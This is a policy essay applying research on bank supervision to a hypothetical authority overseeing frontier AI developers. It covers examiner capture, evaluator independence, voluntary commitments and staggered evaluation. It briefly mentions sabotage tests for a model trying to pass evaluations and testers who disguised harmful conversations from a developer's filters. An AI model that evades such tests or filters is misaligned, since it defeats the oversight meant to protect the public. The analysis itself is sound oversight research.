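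*Inconsistent Regulators* also found no support for the revolving-door theory. The same three economists wrote that study with Sumit Agarwal, so the two findings are less independent than they look. Totals also cannot rule out a bargain between one examiner and one bank. But if the revolving door explained why supervision fails across a whole industry, its effects should show up in the totals.

Local unemployment did predict leniency among state examiners, as did a shortage of money and trained staff. In an early draft, Agarwal and colleagues (2012) described part of this as capture by "industry constituents". By 2013 they wrote that state regulators cared about the local economy. The two descriptions overlap, since an official who spares a struggling bank because the town needs its loans may be trying to serve the public, but the bank still benefits. This kind of leniency seems to come more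 from the shared outlook Kwak describes than from the prospect of a job offer. The same is true of examiners' tendency to be lenient in booms, when bankers and nearly everyone else are optimistic. However, political pressure could produce the same pattern, and nobody has found a good way to measure what examiners privately believe.

The Government Accountability Office's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC had policies to make supervisory decisions more transparent, but that weaknesses in them, including in what examiners had to document, left the agency more exposed to capture than it needed to be. Suppose an examiner drafts a finding, meets the bank's managers and then sends them a non-binding observation instead. The managers may have corrected a mistake or worn the examiner down, and a reviewer can't tell which without the draft and a note of the reasons for the change.

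### The safety of a checklist

Tarullo doubts that capture is the main problem. He thinks examiners miss dangers largely because they do what their leaders ask.

An agency's leaders cannot watch what hundreds of examiners do each day, so they set priorities. The priority may be commercial property loans one year and cybersecurity the next. Leaders seldom remove old priorities, so they accumulate into a checklist, sometimes an actual document. Managers then verify that each team has covered every item.

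An examiner might have 1,000 hours to cover a list of 40 items, or 25 hours for each. She suspects that the bank is taking an unfamiliar risk in a product that is not on the list, but finding out would take 100 hours, so she would have to skip four items. If she skips them and is wrong, she has to explain the omissions at her next performance review. If she completes the list and the bank fails six years later because of that product, she may have changed jobs, and she can show that she did everything her leaders asked.

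Tarullo has put this question to many supervisors over the years, in what he calls a "decidedly unscientific" exercise. They generally answered that a bank failure is unlikely and distant, whereas the consequences of ignoring their leaders' priorities are immediate. Paradoxically, conscientious leaders make the problem worse, because the more dangers they identify, the less time anyone has to find one they missed.

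This account also explains why bankers complain that examiners fuss over trivial matters. Theories of capture do not explain this, because a captured examiner would leave the bankers alone. An examiner who has to show that she covered an item may issue a finding about a minor flaw, or insist on a textbook procedure when the bank's own works. The same incentive can make her too strict about what is on the list and too relaxed about everything else.

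The evidence for Tarullo's theory is thin, consisting mainly of conversations and of bank failures that other theories can also explain. The study by Beyhaghi and colleagues fits the theory only partly. If examiners did little more than follow a common list, their personal strictness should not persist as clearly as it does. But a list can determine which subjects examiners look at and still leave them free to grade harshly or leniently. The theory is about the choice of subjects, which ratings do not record.

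### Which safeguard suits which cause

Wills's work on supervising AI developers lists safeguards such as rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait before joining a firm they have overseen, and having peers review their work. Whether these safeguards help depends on why examiners err.

| Cause | Rotation | Cooling-off period | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope of a job | Helps little if every firm in the industry is a possible employer | Delays the reward | Helps if reviewers also see decisions to drop a matter |
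| Shared outlook | Helps until the new examiner settles in | No effect | Helps if reviewers come from a different circle |
| Hiding old mistakes | Helps, since a successor did not make them | Little effect | Helps |
| Checklist incentive | No effect, because the successor gets the same list | No effect | Makes it worse if reviewers only check the list |
| Personal strictness | Spreads it among firms without reducing it | No effect | Helps most |

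One drawback of rotation is that a new examiner may need a year or more to understand a complicated firm. Rotation also works less well in practice than in theory, as when the new team at Silicon Valley Bank was reluctant to downgrade the bank.

The history of alternating examinations suggests that two examiners together are better than two in turn. State and federal examiners both oversaw state-chartered banks in every period until the rotation began. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and thrifts for two years before and two years after the change. Once examiners took turns, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved, their costs fell and they held slightly less capital against their assets. Congress wanted the lower costs. But the ratings probably improved because the stricter examiner now came half as often, since the banks had not obviously become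 safer.

Cooling-off periods address the cause with the least evidence behind it. Federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of leaving the agency if they had continuing responsibility for that bank. The restriction covers the bank and its holding company but not their competitors. It is still worth having, because it prevents the most blatant deals and makes the agency look more trustworthy. A much longer or broader ban could discourage able people from becoming examiners.

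These safeguards do little to keep examiners from looking only at what is on the checklist. An agency could reserve a fifth of each examiner's hours for subjects that are not on the list, and ask at the annual review how the examiner used them. It would have to give credit for a well-reasoned inquiry that found nothing, or examiners would soon spend the time rechecking subjects on the list. Leaders should also have to remove an item from the list whenever they add one.

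Tarullo believes that artificial intelligence may eventually be the best remedy, because it could give examiners analytical help that agencies cannot afford to hire. A system that read every internal report might flag a strange product that an examiner might not report for fear of hurting their career. Someone would still have to act on the warning, though, and an authority that supervised AI developers would probably have to rent the system from one of them.

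### A handful of developers

An AI authority would have all these problems and far fewer firms to help it detect them. Beyhaghi and colleagues based their simplest model on 3,419 ratings. An authority that graded five developers twice a year would produce ten ratings a year, and the developers, their models and probably the grading scale would change before it had a hundred, so it could not work out statistically which examiners were strict.

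The authority could run the experiment that Agarwal and colleagues describe as ideal, sending two examiners to the same firm at the same time. Suppose it handles 40 possible findings a year. For ten of them, chosen at random, it gives the evidence to a second team that does not know what the first decided. If the teams disagree on four, the authority's leaders should read those cases and rewrite whatever part of the expectation caused the disagreement. Because the sample includes matters that the first team dropped, this would catch leniency as well as severity. If each case took 30 hours, the exercise would take 300 hours a year, much less than a permanent second team would need.

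Horizontal reviews would remain useful, and METR has already shown that evaluators can examine several developers in one exercise. But with only four or five firms, "industry practice" may just mean what the largest safety team does. Even an anonymous comparison might reveal something about competitors' unreleased models, so the authority could tell each developer only how it compared with the published expectation. It should also be slow to press every developer to adopt the same test for sabotage, since they would then all share that test's blind spots.

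#### Pay and staff

The United States has more than 7,000 bank examiners, according to Beyhaghi and colleagues, but their number has not kept up with the size and complexity of the banks. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half between 2001 and 2022, to around 3,700. The five largest banking groups more than tripled their inflation-adjusted assets between 1999 and 2024 and moved into much more complicated businesses. Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to spot hidden risks that the rules do not already contain.

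AI oversight has very few staff so far. METR and Apollo Research each have only six people inside a developer, and New York's DIGIT has barely begun to hire. Pay makes it hard to expand. Most US federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 a year, while senior researchers at the leading developers can earn several times as much, partly in shares. Congress exempted the banking agencies from the usual pay scales, but CAISI has no similar exemption.

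A large pay gap between examiners and developers' staff weakens a cooling-off period. Suppose an examiner earns $190,000 and could earn $700,000 at a developer. Waiting a year would cost her $510,000 once, but she would then earn that much more every year, so the wait would hardly change her plans. A ban that covered only the developer she examined would matter even less, because its competitors would want to hire her too.

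Evidence from banking suggests that an examiner who hopes to work for a developer later would not necessarily be soft on developers in the meantime. Developers would value an examiner who had found real flaws in safety tests. The greater danger is that she would leave after 18 months, just as she had learned the job. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that better-educated regulators tended to stay for shorter periods. Paying examiners more would help, and so would interesting work and access to models that few outsiders see. An authority could also hire people late in their careers, provided that they first sold any shares in the developers. Selling may be difficult while a developer's shares do not trade publicly.

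#### People who know one another

A shared outlook would be harder to avoid in AI than in banking, because the field is small and young. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and other people who test models for nonprofits or governments have similar histories. That experience is partly why they are good at testing models, but it also means that an examiner may have to tell former colleagues that their safety case is inadequate.

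Examiners' ties to AI safety researchers could bias them in either direction. Some researchers join developers because they are unusually worried about AI, and an examiner who shared that worry might be stricter than a legislature intended. Another might trust a developer too much because she admires its safety team. The authority needs some reviewers who can interpret a safety test but have no ties to these researchers, such as nuclear inspectors, accident investigators or statisticians. They would ask naive questions that the examiners occasionally could not answer well.

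#### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Private evaluators, unlike bank examiners, need the developer to invite them back. Access matters more to them than a future job, and the need to keep it could influence how an evaluator phrases a conclusion even if nobody at the developer makes a threat.

Rotation and cooling-off periods would not address this pressure, because it falls on the organization rather than on one employee. Peer review would help somewhat if a second evaluator could see the same evidence, but that evaluator would also need the developer's permission. Fully solving the problem requires someone other than the developer to decide which evaluators get access and for how long.

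A public authority could start by informally asking each developer to accept evaluators from a list for a fixed term of two years, and to explain to the authority why it rejected an evaluator or ended an agreement early. Each evaluator could specialize in one developer, but all would answer one common question, such as whether the sabotage tests would have caught a model that was trying to pass. The authority would then have a few comparable answers from people who did not all depend on the same company. It would at least know if a developer kept rejecting the evaluators who had been toughest elsewhere.

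## Checking whether expectations change conduct

Consistent, independent examiners are worth paying for only if they make firms safer. An authority can easily count the letters it sends and the findings it closes, but those figures measure its own work. It will find it much harder to tell whether a firm would have made the same changes anyway. Economists have studied that question in banking for years, and a few of their methods would work for AI.

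### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing closely supervised banks with the rest tends to give the wrong answer about whether supervision changes conduct, because supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) shows that from 2006 to 2014, the Federal Reserve's examiners spent two to three times as many hours on banking groups with poor ratings as on highly rated ones.

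Suppose 20 weak banks get 3,000 hours of supervision each and two fail, while 20 sound banks get 1,000 hours each and none fails. Supervision may have prevented failures even though the banks that got more of it failed more often, because five of the weak banks might have failed if examiners had left them alone.

Comparing the same banks before and after a change in supervision is not much better, because governments usually tighten supervision after a crisis, when frightened bankers are already cutting back. A convincing study needs some banks to receive more supervision than others for a reason unrelated to their condition. The alternating visits of state and federal examiners provided one such reason. Other economists have used a map drawn in 1913, an office move and the abolition of an agency.

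### What supervision did to banks

#### Big banks in small districts

The Federal Reserve supervises banking groups through 12 regional districts, whose boundaries have stayed the same since 1913 even as banks have relocated. In 2014 the largest group in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would therefore get the attention of senior officials in St. Louis but might be a minor concern in New York.

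Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser selected the five largest groups in each district, plus any that were close to the fifth in size. Examiners spent more than twice as many hours on these groups as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. The economists then matched the selected groups with similar groups that ranked lower in other districts.

The top-ranked groups, which got more attention, had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans than comparison banks (for example, 3% to 3.4% of loans instead of 4%). Their earnings were also steadier, particularly in downturns. The study estimates that 20% more examiner hours went with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which would make a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The top-ranked groups did not grow more slowly or earn less.

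This is good evidence that attention matters, but the study has limits. Being the biggest bank in a region may bring other advantages, such as loyal customers, that also make a bank safer. Hirtle and colleagues tried to account for this but concede that they could not rule it out. They also could not tell which of the examiners' activities helped. The comparison left out the very largest banks, which are the closest equivalent to a frontier AI developer, because no other district had similar banks.

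#### Two supervisors for 500 lenders

In September 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. The only two field supervisors who remained divided almost 500 associations between them, compared with a normal load of no more than three each in later years.

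Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used this accident to study what happens when supervision nearly disappears but the rules stay the same. The office had moved for better transport links, not because of the associations' condition. The case is also unusually relevant to informal methods because only officials in Washington could issue cease-and-desist orders, and they preferred that regional supervisors obtain agreements from the associations whenever possible.

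The associations soon invested more in commercial property, construction and similar ventures, which Congress had only recently allowed. On average, the share of their assets in these investments rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at associations elsewhere, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985.

Those figures are large compared with the associations' capital, which averaged about 3.5% of assets. An association with $100 million in assets would have had $3.5 million of capital and an extra $7 million in risky investments. Losing half of those extra investments would have wiped out its capital. The associations did fail more often, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund more, partly because nobody closed the insolvent ones promptly.

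Early in 1986, other districts lent the Dallas office 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The gap stopped widening when they arrived, although they had never dealt with these associations before.

The pattern does not seem to be due only to the oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana. It also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared associations in Arkansas and Missouri, two neighboring states where oil mattered equally little. Similar commercial banks in the five states had other supervisors and did not take on the same risks.

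The study is probably the strongest evidence that supervision restrains risk. It is weaker evidence about modest changes in supervision, since losing a tenth of the examiners might have made little difference. The emergency staff could also find the risks in a loan book, whereas 250 newcomers at an AI developer might not know where to look.

#### A stricter supervisor

Before the 2008 crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had a reputation for leniency, and two of the largest banks it supervised, Washington Mutual and IndyMac, failed in that crisis. Congress abolished the OTS in 2011 and moved its banks, about a tenth of all US deposit-taking institutions, to the OCC and the FDIC.

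Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, compared these banks with others lending in the same counties and years. Under the new supervisors, the former OTS banks admitted more loan losses, and more of their directors and executives left. Their written agreements with supervisors were more likely to require better stress tests, closer checks on borrowers or proof that senior managers were qualified.

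Under strict supervisors, the former OTS banks lent about 10% more to small businesses, although strictness might have been expected to reduce lending. Their loans did not go bad more often. The increase came mainly from banks with plenty of capital, especially those that had changed their management. Banks with less capital than average lent less.

Granja and Leuz think stricter examiners pushed the banks to judge borrowers better, which let them lend more. The new supervisors also seem to have steered the banks away from mortgages, but that shift did not account for most of the increase in lending. The data did not include individual borrowers, so demand from a bank's own customers may have had some influence on its lending.

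#### What the studies leave open

The studies disagree about whether strict supervision reduces banks' growth and lending. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that banks grew more slowly after an unexpectedly tough rating. Other studies found that closer attention from supervisors did not slow the top-ranked banks, and that supervision by a stricter agency was associated with more small-business lending. These results may be compatible, because a low rating can restrict a bank's expansion immediately, while the benefits of better management take longer to appear.

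Tarullo thinks the research as a whole shows that supervision has made banks safer. But he doubts that supervision is effective enough to deal with serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules, because three of the country's 25 largest banks failed within weeks of one another in 2023.

This evidence is hard to apply to an AI authority, mainly because all these supervisors had legal powers. Nobody has tested the effect of supervisory meetings without those powers. Studies of published guidance come somewhat closer, because they test the effect of a particular non-binding text.

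### Guidance on commercial property

The guidance on commercial property lending that members of Congress attacked in 2006 became final that December. Under the final text, a bank could expect closer scrutiny if it met either of two criteria:

- its loans for construction and land came to at least 100% of its capital;
- its commercial property loans came to at least 300% of its capital and had grown by at least 50% in three years.

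A bank with $50 million of capital would therefore attract attention if it had $50 million in construction loans. It could keep the loans if it managed the risk well, because the guidance stated that "numeric indicators do not constitute limits." The growth condition was a concession to banks that had held many such loans for years without trouble, though it exempted only 17% of the banks above the 300% line.

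The agencies' criteria were good indicators of risk. The Federal Reserve's *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance* found that 23% of the banks that exceeded both criteria failed in the three-year downturn that followed, compared with 0.5% of those that exceeded neither. Banks over the construction criterion accounted for about 80% of the deposit insurance fund's losses from 2007 to 2011.

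Those figures show that the guidance identified the right banks, but not that it changed their conduct. The share of banks over at least one criterion fell from 31% in 2006 to 11% at the end of 2011. That doesn't by itself show success, though an agency could easily present it that way, because a bank that fails also leaves the list. Bassett and Marsh (2014), in *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation*, found that more than 35% of the banks above the 300% line at the end of 2005 had failed or merged with another bank by 2011.

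Bassett and Marsh therefore looked for a change in behavior that the property slump could not explain. They compared banks above and below the thresholds, before and after the guidance, controlling for local economic conditions and the quality of each bank's loans. Once the guidance was final, property lending grew substantially more slowly at banks above the thresholds than at banks below them. The same kinds of bank had not behaved this way around the 2001 recession.

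The timing also suggests that banks were responding to the text. Those far above the thresholds began to cut back as soon as the agencies published the draft, and cut back twice as fast once it was final. Those just above the thresholds may have hoped that lobbying would raise the thresholds enough to spare them, and cut back only after it failed to do so.

The guidance also had side effects. Banks above the thresholds lent less to businesses and more to households, including through home loans, shortly before house prices collapsed. The slowdown in property lending came too late for many banks, which had made the dangerous loans before the agencies finished answering comments. Bassett and Marsh also acknowledge that the effects of guidance issued just before a crash are hard to separate from those of the crash itself.

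So the guidance changed lending, even though it was not binding and many members of Congress opposed it. It might have prevented more failures if the agencies had issued it two or three years earlier, but the opposition would probably have been even stronger in the middle of a boom.

### Guidance on leveraged loans

For example, some lending moved elsewhere after the 2013 guidance on leveraged loans, which warned about debt above six times a company's annual earnings.

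Banks did not respond much at first. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* that the guidance affected mainly large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies issued important clarifications. *Prudential Policies and Their Impact on Credit in the United States* similarly found that regulated banks' share of new term loans to risky companies fell notably after the agencies answered frequently asked questions in 2014.

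The delay has at least two possible explanations. Banks may not have understood the original text, or they may have understood it and waited to see whether examiners were serious. An authority would want to know which was true, because clearer writing would solve the first problem and follow-up visits would solve the second. To find out, it could ask firms what they think the guidance means before clarifying it.

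When the banks did cut back, lenders outside bank supervision took over much of the business. Kim and colleagues did not find that these lenders had looser standards than banks, but found that they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the additional loans.

Suppose a bank declines to lend $650 million to a company with earnings of $100 million. An investment fund makes the loan instead and borrows $300 million of it from the same bank. The bank's record on leveraged loans improves, and its depositors are safer than if it had made the loan itself, because the fund's investors would lose $350 million before the bank lost anything. But the company has just as much debt, and the bank still bears some of the risk through its loan to the fund. An examiner who counted only leveraged loans would overstate the improvement.

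The OCC (2025) withdrew the guidance jointly with the FDIC, saying it had been too restrictive and had driven business to nonbanks. That shift is a reason to look at the whole market before judging such guidance. It does not establish that withdrawal was the best answer, because bank supervision is partly meant to keep certain risks away from insured deposits.

### What AI developers did with their promises

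AI developers have made many promises that no law required. To judge whether a promise has worked, one has to ask separately whether the developer published a policy, whether it followed the policy, and whether it became less dangerous as a result. For example, if a developer announces that an independent person will check every model's sabotage tests, anyone can confirm the announcement, but only someone with inside information can confirm that the checks take place. Even if they do, the checkers may never find a mistake.

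#### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Others joined later, including Apple in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly done. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

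The study cannot show that the commitments caused the good scores, because it has no measurements from before July 2023 and no comparison with similar companies that made no commitments. Companies that join a safety group may already have been more willing to take the promised steps, and they had more reason to publicize them. A low score can also mean that a company acted but did not say so.

The study criticizes the government as well as the companies. Many of the commitments were so vague that it was unclear what would fulfill them, and nobody set up a way to monitor them or to tell the public about progress. Two years later, it was still highly uncertain from public information what the companies had done. Bank examiners would have roughly the same problem if they sent a bank a letter and never went back to check.

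#### Seoul, Brussels and the developers' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published one by the spring of 2025. That is a respectable record for a promise without penalties, but some of the developers had a framework before the summit, including Anthropic, whose framework dated from 2023.

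Whether a company has kept such a promise can depend on how its terms are defined. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Google described the earlier release as experimental. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. An expectation that defined "release" could have prevented most of this argument.

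The EU's code of practice is more specific, but a signature is still a poor measure of whether a company follows it. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office can compare the model reports it receives with other information from the company, but outsiders usually cannot.

Assessors with inside access can better see whether developers follow their own frameworks, but they may still disagree with a developer about whether it has reached a threshold. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggest that this can happen even when the developer is ready to follow every step its framework requires above the threshold.

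Evidence from 2026 is also harder to interpret as a test of voluntary promises, because California's law and the European Commission's power to fine developers both took effect that year. If developers kept more of their promises, the threat of a penalty may be part of the reason.

#### Changes after private testing

In at least two documented cases, a government institute's private findings led a developer to change its safeguards. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found a way to disguise harmful conversations from its filters. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards in response, to stop the whole class of attack rather than the one example.

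These cases are better evidence of influence than a published policy, because one can trace each finding to a specific change. But neither change required the developer to give up a product or wait two months, and in both cases the account comes from the developer. If the institutes recorded each recommendation and the developer's response, a reviewer could calculate how often developers agreed and whether they refused demanding requests more often than easy ones.

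### A small evaluation plan

An AI authority could learn more than this by planning its evaluation before publishing its first expectation. Suppose the hypothetical page on independent checks before a model's first internal use applies to five developers. The page expires after 12 months, so the authority has a year to find out whether it works.

#### Measures before and after

The authority should measure each of the three achievements separately, and watch for activity that moves elsewhere.

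| Question | Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a policy? | Developers with a written procedure for independent checks | A procedure may exist only on paper |
| Do staff follow it? | Share of models checked before first internal use | Staff may relabel early use as "testing" |
| Does it reduce danger? | Share of planted errors that checkers find, and changes made because of objections | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |
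| Has the activity moved? | Large models trained or used outside the page's scope | The authority sees little of what unsupervised firms do |

The first measurements should cover the year before anyone had heard of the page. Developers may change their conduct as soon as they see a draft, as the banks furthest above the property thresholds did, and a baseline taken after the draft would miss that part of the effect. The authority could use existing records, such as the dates when staff first used each model and the dates of the test reports.

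The authority should be careful with incident counts. A developer that starts looking harder for misbehavior will find more of it, just as the former OTS banks admitted more losses under stricter supervisors. A rise in reported incidents during the first few months may therefore be a good sign. Planted errors are a less ambiguous measure. With a senior executive's consent, the authority could insert ten known mistakes into copies of test results and give the copies to the checkers. If the checkers found three mistakes before the page took effect and eight a year later, the checks would have improved.

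Catastrophes are too rare to use as a measure. The largest banks also seldom fail, so economists who studied them used bad loans and unstable earnings instead. They had decades of evidence connecting those measures with failure. Without similar evidence, an AI authority would have to choose its measures partly by argument and replace any that proved uninformative.

#### Staggered introduction

If all five developers improve at once, the authority will not know whether its page was responsible, because a new testing tool or a frightening incident could have had the same effect. The authority would do better to publish the page for everyone and stagger the examiners' follow-up visits. It could choose two developers by lot to visit in the first month and visit the other three in the sixth.

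Suppose the share of models checked before use rises from 40% to 85% at the two developers visited early, and from 45% to 60% at the others over the same five months. The best estimate of the visits' effect is the difference between the two increases, 45 minus 15, or 30 percentage points. The page itself, or something unrelated, may have caused the 15-point rise at the other developers.

Five developers are very few for this kind of comparison. There are ten ways to choose two developers out of five, so even if the visits had no effect, a random draw would pick the two biggest improvers one time in ten. The authority could get stronger evidence by repeating the exercise. If it staggered three unrelated expectations, with a fresh draw for each, the early pair would improve most all three times by chance only about one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

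The authority should not delay visits about an urgent danger for the sake of an experiment. In most other cases, a small team could not visit all five developers in the same month anyway, so choosing the order at random would have almost no downside.

#### Unannounced checks

Some banks adjusted their accounts in the months before a federal examination, and a developer could tidy its records before a visit. Examiners should therefore make some visits without warning. If each week every developer had a one in 13 chance of an unannounced visit, each would receive about four a year and could never assume that the next was far off.

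In a short, unannounced check, an examiner could pick a model that staff were using that day, ask who had checked its tests, and speak to that person. Comparing the results with those of announced visits would show how much of the improvement was for the examiners' benefit. Choosing whom to inspect at random would also remove the tendency to visit troubled firms most. Granja and Leuz mention a study of small Italian banks in which random inspections were followed by a shift in lending toward healthier borrowers, particularly at banks that improved their governance afterward.

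The authority would need the developers' agreement or a statute to make unannounced visits. A developer might reasonably insist that visitors pass security checks in advance, as long as it did not learn the date of the visit.

#### Activity that moves elsewhere

The page covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the authority should watch for ways around it:

- several new models trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, when there had been few before;
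- a supervised developer that moves risky internal work to a contractor, an affiliate or a foreign office;
- customers who switch to models from developers the page does not cover;
- a supervised developer that invests in an unsupervised one, or rents it computing power.

The last item is equivalent to a bank lending to the fund that took over its leveraged loans. Examiners could learn about it, and about contractors and affiliates, from the supervised developers' records. For the rest, the authority would have to rely on cloud providers, customers and published estimates of the computing power each model used.

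A few such cases would not mean the page had failed. If a customer moved to a smaller, less capable model, the danger might well have fallen. If a developer moved the same model to an affiliate to avoid the checks, the authority should extend the page to affiliates. Before the first visit, the authority should write down what results would lead it to extend the page, rewrite it or let it expire, because by the end of the year its staff will have become attached to the page.
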